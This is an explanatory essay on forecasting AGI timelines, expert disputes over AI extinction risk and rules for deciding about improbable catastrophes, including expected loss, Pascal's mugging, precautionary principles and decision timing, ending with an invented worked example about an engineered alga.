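Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, put present uplift at 2, the uplift needed at 20 and the doubling time at five months. That gives 5 × log₂(19), or about 21 months. The inputs are uncertain, though. Anthropic's employees estimated their own uplift at around 4, while METR measured 1.04 to 1.2 in a study but thought that result was too low. If present uplift were 1.04, the same formula would give about 44 months.

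The group also compares events with *AI 2027*, the detailed scenario it published in 2025. Progress at 75% of the scenario's pace would bring an automated coder in mid-2027, and at 60% in early 2028. All the group's forecasts now assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, without governments slowing it down, which the group admits it had not made clear before. Anyone who expects governments to intervene should expect later dates.

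Definitions can move a date even further than such assumptions. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND review that staff revised from a draft written mainly by language models, describes a large survey of AI researchers. The median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047. For the full automation of labour, which also requires employers to adopt the machines, it was 2116, 69 years later. Different wordings of the same definition can shift the answer by 10 to 15 years. The dates also change from survey to survey. In one conducted just a year earlier, the 2047 figure was 13 years later.

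These dates are for the arrival of AGI, not for a catastrophe. After AGI arrives, its goals would still have to conflict with ours, it would have to gain enough access to do great harm, and people would have to fail to stop it. Someone could accept both the panel's 80% chance of AGI before 2100 and the tournament experts' 3% chance that AI causes extinction by then, and think that AI could cause extinction only after AGI arrives. To be consistent, they would have to put the chance of AI causing extinction by 2100, if AGI arrives before then, at 3.75% (3% divided by 80%).

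An AI catastrophe could happen before AGI arrives. Bengio argues that a system good enough at AI research could speed up progress enormously without first matching people at everything else. Richards and colleagues note that a flawed, unintelligent program with control of nuclear weapons could kill millions.

Forecasts of when AI will reach a capability are most useful for judging when to start preparing. Bengio points out that laws, regulators and treaties take years or even decades to put in place. If that is right, preparing for a capability that may be ten years away could already be urgent, as with mirror bacteria.

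### Six public statements

Sorting a few well-known claims by the question each addresses shows how much each leaves unanswered. The Center for AI Safety, a research group in San Francisco, published the first in May 2023 with the signatures of many leading AI researchers. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) summarises the views of the AI researcher Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy from podcast interviews. Cappelen and colleagues give the view of the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, and Swoboda and colleagues quote the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell. Sarma and colleagues report the claim about the next few years.

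| Statement | What it answers | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Safety: reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority | Severity | Probability and date |
| Some heads of AI laboratories: AGI will arrive in one to four years | Date of a capability | Whether it leads to harm, and how bad the harm would be |
| Marcus: larger language models alone will not produce AGI, because they will not learn to plan | Feasibility of one route to AGI | Other routes, and what would follow from them |
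| LeCun: the dangers are overstated, because AI will improve gradually and countermeasures will keep up | Probability, in words | A figure and a period |
| Yampolskiy: nobody can guarantee permanent control of a superintelligence | Possibility of lasting safety, if someone builds one | When anyone will build one, and how soon control would fail |
| Mitchell: the claim that AI could destroy humanity is very unlikely and speculative | Probability, in words | A figure and a period |

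Several of these positions are compatible. The 2023 statement gives no probability, so a signatory could agree with Mitchell that extinction is very unlikely and still want governments to work to prevent it. Readers may miss this because people tend to take "risk" and "could" to mean that something is fairly probable. Marcus could be right about language models and the laboratory heads could be right about the date, if somebody finds a better method in time.

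Yampolskiy compares permanent AI safety with a perpetual motion machine, since it would mean keeping extremely complex software free of errors for a hundred years or more. His claim is also easy to overstate, because the lack of a guarantee doesn't make failure likely in any particular year. A dam's chance of failing this year may be tiny even though nobody can guarantee that it will stand forever.

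### Where the two sides part

Koçak and colleagues traced the dispute between LeCun and Yampolskiy to whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep pace, whether well-behaved AI systems could make failures recoverable, and whether the usual pattern of threat and countermeasure applies when there is no second chance. Both men regard human extinction as unacceptable.

The study, which first appeared in December 2025 and which the three researchers revised in September 2026, used language models to break down what guests had said about AI on the Lex Fridman podcast. On existential risk it found 87 optimistic conclusions and 106 pessimistic ones. Pairing them across different speakers gave 9,182 combinations, of which 82% contradicted each other. For those, the models looked for root disagreements, meaning ones that would remain even if the speakers resolved all the others.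 On average, the roots were:

| Type of disagreement | Share of roots | Share of all premises |
|---|---|---|
| Causes (what leads to what) | 40.1% | 28.6% |
| Forecasts | 25.7% | 10.7% |
| Present facts | 19.0% | 38.6% |
| Values | 11.1% | 16.6% |

The speakers spent much of their time on present facts, but they disagreed more about how AI would develop and what would follow. Of the four questions, they disagreed mainly over probability and imminence. Pessimists most often argued that a misaligned superintelligence would pursue goals that had no place for humans, and optimists that there is no credible near-term path to superintelligence.

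Podcast guests are a small and unusual group, and what they say in public may differ from their real reasons. Two people checked 200 of the extracted arguments and had no reservations about 196, but they were checking whether the models had extracted the arguments correctly, not how well the models had classified the disagreements. The analysis covers only conclusions that contradict each other, so it may also miss people who seem to disagree only because they mean different things by "doom".

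If the finding is right, evidence could narrow the dispute, because researchers can test claims about causes and check forecasts against later events, but this may not happen quickly. Koçak and colleagues mention an earlier project that also found that opposing experts differed over causes and forecasts. Those experts worked together for months, but their views barely moved closer.

### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

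Some critics set the four questions aside and object that talk of extinction draws attention away from harms that AI already causes, such as biased decisions, false information and loss of privacy. If they are right, that is a reason to talk about the danger differently, or less, but it has no bearing on how likely extinction is.

Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct the argument as attributing four effects to talk of extinction: it increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates, lets companies steer discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to write laws for future AI. For each effect, they ask whether it exists, whether talk of extinction causes it, and whether it would distract anyone. Investment in generative AI grew almost eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but they think the success of ChatGPT explains both the investment and the alarm.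 On legislation, they point to California, where the governor signed bills against deepfakes and vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risks.

They conclude that the argument is largely unsupported, but concede that some trade-offs are real. For example, cleaning training data to remove bias might do nothing to prevent loss of control. One of the authors works at the Future of Life Institute, which called in 2023 for a six-month pause in AI development, so the paper does not come from a neutral party. It also gives few examples, and a critic could choose others.

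The evidence about individuals is better. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran experiments in which some participants read about catastrophic dangers from AI. According to *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), the reading made them more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about current harms. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* quotes Hoes as saying that the 10,800 participants consistently put present threats such as bias, misinformation and job losses ahead of extinction.

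With that many participants, the experiments would probably have detected any large distraction effect. They are less informative about Richards and colleagues' version of the argument, which concerns limited resources. A survey respondent can be very worried about two problems at once, but a parliament can pass only so many laws a year, and grant money spent on one problem can't be spent on another.

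*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025), which tested messages on 1,063 respondents, argues that warnings of extinction have failed to produce lasting public action, and that people become more concerned when they hear about jobs, relationships and mental health. If this is right, warnings of extinction mobilise the public too weakly to draw much of its attention away from other harms, though they may still influence officials and funders. To find out whether the warnings divert resources from other harms, researchers would need records of how much money, staff and legislative time went to each kind of harm as the warnings became more common.

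## Deciding what to do about an improbable catastrophe

Governments usually have to decide what to do about a feared catastrophe before experts agree on its possibility, probability, imminence or severity. They also need to know what each possible measure would achieve and cost. Philosophers and economists have proposed several rules for combining these considerations, but each leads to bad decisions in some cases.

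### Expected loss

The simplest rule is to compare expected losses. Suppose risk A has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year and would kill a million people, while risk B has a 1 in a million chance each year and would kill a billion. Each comes to 1,000 expected deaths a year, so by this rule they are equally bad.

Now suppose that each estimate has a 1% chance of resting on an unsound argument, and that the yearly chance of disaster is 1 in 1,000 if it does. By the argument-failure formula from the collider dispute, the probabilities become:

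A: 0.99 × 10⁻³ + 0.01 × 10⁻³ = 10⁻³

B: 0.99 × 10⁻⁶ + 0.01 × 10⁻³ ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻⁵

A's expected deaths stay at 1,000 a year, but B's rise about elevenfold, to 11,000. Ord and colleagues point out that an allowance for error that barely changes a probability of 10% can double a probability of 0.001%.

The result depends on the assumed 1 in 1,000, which is a guess, as it was for the collider, so it isn't enough to conclude that B deserves eleven times as much money. If that figure were 1 in 100,000, B would rise by only 9%. If it were 1 in 10, A would double and B would rise about a thousandfold.

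Expected loss also measures the size of a problem, not how much a countermeasure would reduce it. If the same sum of money could either halve A or reduce B by 2%, spending it on A would save an expected 500 lives a year, while spending it on B would save only 220.

For B, the best first step may be to have someone independent check the argument. If the check lowered the chance of a flaw from 1% to 0.1%, the expected loss would fall to about 2,000 deaths a year. If it found a flaw, the expected loss would rise to a million a year. The result would show how much is worth spending on prevention, although the check would not prevent a disaster by itself.

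Finally, the rule counts a billion deaths as exactly a thousand times as bad as a million. Someone who thinks B is worse than that, because civilisation might not recover, can give it more weight when judging severity.

### Tiny probabilities and enormous stakes

Judging by expected loss leads to the strangest choices when the probability is minute and the stakes have no limit. Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal's mugging*, imagined a mugger who has forgotten his weapon but still asks the mathematician Blaise Pascal for his wallet. (The name comes from a 2007 blog post by Eliezer Yudkowsky.) The mugger claims to have magical powers and promises to repay Pascal in extra days of happy life. Pascal puts the chance of this at one in 10 quadrillion, so the mugger offers him 1,000 quadrillion days. Pascal's expected gain is then 100 happy days, and his wallet is worth about one to him, so he hands it over.

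Pascal had a better defence earlier in the conversation. When the mugger offered him 20,000 livres for the 10 in his wallet, he replied that he found this much harder to believe than an offer of 100. If the probability falls faster than the promise grows, a bigger promise is worth less. Pascal lost because he later agreed to assign the same probability to every promise. The same defence works against someone who raises a claimed death toll a thousandfold without offering more evidence.

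But refusing all such gambles has its own difficulties. *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) describes a dying person with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket with a 99.9% chance of giving ten years. He then offers a hundred years at 99.9% of that probability, and so on. Each trade seems worth making, because it multiplies the years by ten and lowers the probability by only a thousandth. But after 50,000 trades, the ticket works with a probability of less than one in 10²¹, and its holder almost certainly dies that night.

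Beckstead and Thomas show that every theory of such gambles has at least one of three awkward features. A reckless theory recommends giving up any certain good, however large, for a tiny chance of a sufficiently enormous one. A timid theory sometimes allows people to turn down an arbitrarily large gain to avoid a tiny drop in the probability of winning. The third kind of theory denies that the last ticket in a series must be better than the first if each ticket is better than the one before.

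The same problem arises with losses. A timid planner would sometimes accept a risk of a vastly larger disaster to avoid a very slightly higher risk of a smaller one. Beckstead and Thomas find timidity especially hard to defend here, since an additional year of suffering seems just as bad no matter how many came before it.

Barrett (2024), in *In Defence of Moderation*, argues that we can still refuse to pursue minute chances. In one example, a donor can save a thousand lives for certain or fund research with a 10⁻¹⁸ chance of producing 10²⁷ happy lives. The research has an expected value of a billion lives, but Barrett thinks the donor should save the thousand. He doesn't think a ceiling on value is the right justification. If saving a thousand lives already brought the total close to the ceiling, the donor would have to reject the research even if it had a 90% chance of success.

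Barrett prefers to ignore tiny probabilities, but it isn't obvious which ones. Any outcome becomes improbable if we describe it in enough detail, so a rule to ignore improbable outcomes could exclude everything. The version he finds most attractive ignores tiny chances that one's own choice will make an enormous difference. This rule is risky for dangers that many people create together. If a million people each add a one-in-10-billion chance of a pandemic, each might ignore their own contribution, although the total risk is about one in 10,000.

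Lundgren and Stefánsson (2020), in *Against the De Minimis Principle*, object to any threshold below which people may ignore a risk. They argue that such a threshold will either lead people to ignore risks they shouldn't, even someone's certain death, or be unusable for people with limited information and time. Small risks to many people can add up to a near-certain death. If a pollutant gives each of 8 billion people an independent one-in-a-billion chance of dying, the expected number of deaths is eight, and the chance that at least one person dies is 99.97%. A regulator can avoid ignoring such a risk by adding up the risk to everyone, but the threshold was supposed to save regulators from doing this for every tiny risk.

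Smith's *In Defence of Normic De Minimis Expected Utility Theory* bases the threshold for ignoring an event on how much special explanation the event would need, rather than on its probability. For example, building materials usually release very little radon, a radioactive gas, but this doesn't entitle a builder to ignore the possibility that a particular batch releases a lot. If the batch has passed a thorough test, a high level would need explaining, and the builder may be entitled to ignore that possibility.

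Smith also considers a shopper choosing between two grocery shops. The trip to one is slightly more likely to end in a crash with a diplomat's car that indirectly causes a nuclear war. Smith thinks the shopper may ignore this risk and compare prices. Lundgren and Stefánsson (2023), in *Can the Normic de minimis Expected Utility Theory save the de minimis Principle?*, reject this version of the threshold too, and Smith quotes them as saying that the most extreme risks clearly should not count as negligible.

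Most real disputes about catastrophes don't depend on this puzzle. One in 10 quadrillion is billions of times smaller than even the low estimates for a flu laboratory that allow for safeguards failing together. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) makes the same point about AI, where the claimed probabilities are "very far from tiny". It adds that managing risks unavoidably involves imprecise and contested probabilities. The engineers who warned about the space shuttle *Challenger*, for example, had no large statistical trials to rely on.

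A claimed probability still needs support, because the mugger could just as easily have told Pascal that his chance of getting the money was 10%.

### Precautionary principles

Precautionary principles are rules for acting against a serious threat before the evidence is complete. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* compares two well-known versions. Under the Rio Declaration of 1992, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. The Wingspread Statement of 1998 goes further by calling for precautionary measures and placing the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity.

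Neither version says exactly what to do. One way to make a principle precise is the maximin rule, which means choosing the option with the best worst case. Another is minimax regret, which means choosing the option whose result could fall least far short of the best available. The encyclopedia tests both on an example by Hansson, in which a lake is dying and scientists disagree about whether iron acetate would save it. The death of the lake counts as −12, and the chemical's harm to animals as −5:

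| | The chemical saves the lake | The lake recovers anyway | The lake dies anyway | Worst result | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add the chemical | −5 | −5 | −17 | −17 | 5 |
| Do nothing | −12 | 0 | −12 | −12 | 7 |

One should do nothing under maximin, because the worst outcome is then −12 instead of −17, but add the chemical under minimax regret, because the largest regret is then 5 instead of 7. So two reasonable versions of "better safe than sorry" lead to opposite actions. Even a rough probability would help, because on these figures adding the chemical has the better expected result if its chance of saving the lake is above 5/12, or about 42%.

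Maximin can also be far too cautious, since it gives no weight to how unlikely the worst case is. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner therefore restricted it in 2006 to cases that meet four conditions:

- Nobody has reliable probabilities for the outcomes.
- The decision-makers care relatively little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees.
- The other options could have unacceptable outcomes.
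- The outcomes are realistic.

Mirror bacteria come close to meeting all four conditions, because the probabilities are unknown and not creating them would sacrifice very little. The flu experiments don't clearly meet the second condition, since their supporters hope the research will help prevent natural pandemics.

*Climate Uncertainty, Real Possibilities and the Precautionary Principle* (Hopster 2021) builds on a broader version of the precautionary principle by the philosopher Daniel Steel. Steel's version has three parts: a harm, enough evidence to take the harm seriously, and a remedy. The remedy should be proportionate to the threat and should not do more damage than it prevents. Uncertainty should not be an excuse for doing nothing. Hopster adds that the worse the harm, the less evidence one needs before acting.

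On its own, that addition would let anyone justify any precaution by imagining a big enough disaster. Hopster therefore requires the threat to be a realistic possibility before its severity can lower the standard of evidence. He reports that scholars of precaution, including Gregor Betz and Gardiner, agree on this requirement. Signs that a possibility is realistic include a well-understood mechanism, independent lines of evidence, agreement among good experts and similar past events. Hopster thinks fears about the health effects of 5G phone networks do not meet this requirement, because they seem to have no credible scientific basis.

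Hopster recommends ordinary cost-benefit analysis when the probabilities are well known and precaution when they are very uncertain. If the realistic range for a catastrophe runs from 0.001% to 10%, he would focus on the 10%. For a disaster that kills a million people, the expected loss is 10 deaths at the bottom of that range and 100,000 at the top, so the amount of precaution depends almost entirely on who sets the upper limit and on what evidence. If evidence didn't constrain that limit, the less anyone knew about a technology, the more precaution it would seem to need.

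Hopster also proposes allowing for weak evidence by multiplying the probability from a model by the chance that the model is right. If a model gives an ice sheet an 18% chance of starting to collapse and has a 70% chance of being right, the product is 12.6%. But this assumes that the ice sheet can't start to collapse if the model is wrong. If it would still have a 10% chance in that case, the argument-failure formula adds 3 percentage points, for a total of 15.6%. Leaving out this second term matters far more for very small probabilities. For risk B above, multiplying alone gives just under one in a million, while the full formula gives eleven times as much.

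Sunstein's main criticism is that precautions carry risks too, so a principle that forbids risky actions would also forbid precautions. Banning nuclear power might prevent an accident but increase coal burning. Munthe (2020), in *Precautionary Principle (version 2)*, replies that this criticism refutes only rigid versions of the principle. A better version would judge every option by the same standard, including leaving things as they are, and ask whether the "price of precaution" is acceptable. Munthe's reply seems right, but it makes precaution less distinctive, because weighing the harms of acting against the harms of not acting is close to cost-benefit analysis, though severe harms and poor information may get more weight.

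### Mere possibility arguments

Sometimes there is no evidence to weigh, only a claim that something can happen. *Great Uncertainty About Small Things* (Hansson, 2005) distinguishes two forms of this "mere possibility argument". In the negative form, we should not do A because it can lead to something bad, and in the positive form, we should do A because it can lead to something good. People used both to argue about nanotechnology, which some thought could lead to mind control and others thought could cure major diseases. Hansson noticed that each side recognised the uncertainty in the other's predictions but played down the uncertainty in its own.

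These arguments aren't always bad. Hansson imagines a visitor to an arms factory who picks up a newly made pistol, puts it to his head for fun and is about to pull the trigger. Someone says, "You never know, it can be loaded." The visitor has no particular reason to think it is loaded, but he should obviously put it down.

The warning is convincing because the visitor loses nothing by heeding it. Everyone also knows that some pistols are loaded, so the warning is based on more than a lack of knowledge. Hansson contrasts it with the argument that research on tiny devices that deliver drugs inside the body should stop because the devices may turn out to be toxic after many years. Stopping the research could mean giving up better treatments, so a bare possibility of harm isn't enough reason to do it.

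Hansson's larger worry is that people can construct arguments like these against anything. Almost any action could start a social conflict that ends in war, and so could doing nothing. He proposes two tests for finding the arguments that deserve attention.

The test of alternative effects is to look for an opposite effect that is at least as plausible and important. Suppose someone opposes the development of insect-sized flying robots because armies could use them for attacks. The same robots could gather intelligence, which might make war less likely. The argument against the robots fails unless there is some reason to think that attacks are more plausible or matter more. If the two effects are equally plausible and important, this doesn't show that anyone should build the robots.

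The test of alternative causes is to ask whether the effect is just as plausible without the technology. Critics warned that nanotechnology would widen the gap between rich and poor. Hansson replies that almost any useful new technology might do this, including whatever researchers would develop instead, so this risk isn't a reason to oppose nanotechnology in particular.

Both tests rely on judging whether one possibility is less plausible than another, and people will often disagree about that. But under these tests, someone who says that something "can" happen must explain why it is more likely with the technology than without it. Pascal could have used them against the mugger, since a stranger with magical powers might just as well reward him for keeping his wallet. Barrett doubts that such possibilities always cancel out exactly, and when the stakes are unlimited, even a tiny imbalance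 between them can determine the choice.

Hansson (2011), in *Coping with the unpredictable effects of future technologies*, later made the tests part of a five-step procedure:

1. Search for mere possibility arguments that point in different directions.
2. Have scientists evaluate them, which may refute some and make others more specific.
3. Apply the two tests.
4. Judge how serious the remaining arguments are. A danger is more serious if it is new, has no limits in space or time, or interferes with a complex system.
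5. Look for a course of action that people will be able to defend afterwards, however things turn out.

The second step is what physicists did with the fear of igniting the atmosphere.

### How long a decision can wait

Even a correct decision is useless if it comes too late. If a harm could come in 15 years and prevention takes 12, work must start within 3:

latest safe start = earliest date of harm − lead time

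Both numbers are usually uncertain. If the project takes 25% longer than planned, its lead time is 15 years and work has to start today. The 15 years also has to run to the earliest plausible date of the harm, because starting in time for the average date would leave people unprotected in many of the cases where the harm arrives early.

Starting immediately isn't always best, because a few years of research may show that prevention is unnecessary. Suppose a threat has a 10% chance of being real. If it is, the harm will strike at some point between 15 and 35 years from now, with every date equally likely, and cost $400 billion. A prevention programme takes 12 years, costs $20 billion and works perfectly once it is finished. A study costs $1 billion and gives the right answer 90% of the time, whether or not the threat is real. The expected costs in billions of dollars, ignoring interest, are:

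| Plan | Study | Programme | Harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 40 | 40 |
| Start the programme now | 0 | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Study for 3 years, then decide | 1 | 3.6 | 4 | 8.6 |
| Study for 5 years, then decide | 1 | 3.6 | 7.6 | 12.2 |
| Study for 15 years, then decide | 1 | 3.6 | 25.6 | 30.2 |

The three-year study is the best plan because it ends just in time. Every further year of study adds $1.8 billion to the expected cost, which is why the delay fallacy is harmful. A study lasting more than about nine years is therefore worse than starting the programme now.

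In this example, half of the programmes that begin after a study are unnecessary, because a 10% error rate among the many unreal threats produces as many alarms as a 90% success rate among the few real ones. These false alarms account for $1.8 billion of the expected cost, much less than the $36 billion of expected harm that the three-year study and any programme prevent. An unnecessary programme is therefore not evidence that the decision was wrong. But if the programme cost $200 billion instead of $20 billion, an alarm from the same study would no longer justify it. The threat would still have only a 50% chance of being real, so a government would pay $200 billion to prevent an expected harm of $200 billion and would not recover the cost of the study.

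These calculations assume that money can measure the harm and that the study's error rate is known. When the harm is irreversible or the error rate is a guess, a government has good reason to start the programme earlier. It can also do the slow, inexpensive parts, such as design work, while the study is under way. Munthe adds, in favour of waiting, that basing a decision on information one could have improved may itself be a moral failing.

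### A working procedure

A decision-maker can begin by writing down the scenario as a chain of events. The next step is to judge its possibility, probability, imminence and severity separately, stating the period and conditions for each judgment and what finding would change it. No one should recommend an action before completing these steps.

Suppose a company has bred an alga that absorbs carbon dioxide much faster than wild plankton, and wants to grow it on 20 farms in the open sea. The possible catastrophe is that the alga escapes, establishes itself in the wild, spreads across an ocean and displaces the plankton that fish depend on, so that people in fishing countries starve. All figures here are invented.

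Experts estimate a 90% chance that the alga escapes within 30 years, a 5% chance that an escaped alga establishes itself, and a 10% chance that it then spreads across an ocean and causes a famine. Multiplying these gives 0.45%. The experts also think there is a 5% chance that their reasoning is unsound, and a 5% chance of disaster if it is, which brings the total to about 0.7%.

| Question | Answer | Finding that would change it |
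|---|---|---|
| Possibility | The alga displaces wild plankton in seawater tanks, but nobody knows whether it can survive an ocean winter | The alga always dies in tanks kept at winter temperatures |
| Probability | About 0.7% over 30 years, with 20 farms and a fertile alga | Escaped algae establish themselves more or less often than expected in enclosed trials |
| Imminence | Farms could open in 2032, and a famine could follow from 2042 | The alga spreads faster than expected, or the farms open later |
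| Severity | Between 1 million and 20 million deaths, and fisheries that may never recover, but no threat to humanity's survival | Fishing countries find other food, or researchers find a way to remove the alga |

The expected loss is between about 7,000 and 140,000 deaths. The danger passes Hansson's test of alternative causes, because the tank results give a reason to fear this alga more than ordinary seaweed farming. The danger also has a known mechanism and some experimental support, so it is a realistic possibility in Hopster's sense.

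A sterile strain would remove most of the danger, but would take eight years to develop. It has to be ready before the first farm opens, because nobody could recall a fertile alga once it had spread. The company therefore can't wait until 2034 to begin, even though no famine could happen before 2042. If work starts at the beginning of 2027, the strain will be ready at the beginning of 2035, three years after the planned opening.

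On these figures, the government should allow the company to grow the alga in closed tanks, forbid fertile algae in the open sea and have work on the sterile strain begin at once. It should also pay for the winter test, which is cheap and could finish long before 2032. These precautions could mean losing up to three years of carbon removal, and the company should have the chance to show that the delay would do more harm than it prevents. If the alga dies in every winter test, the government could let the farms open in 2032 after all, at least in seas that get that cold.
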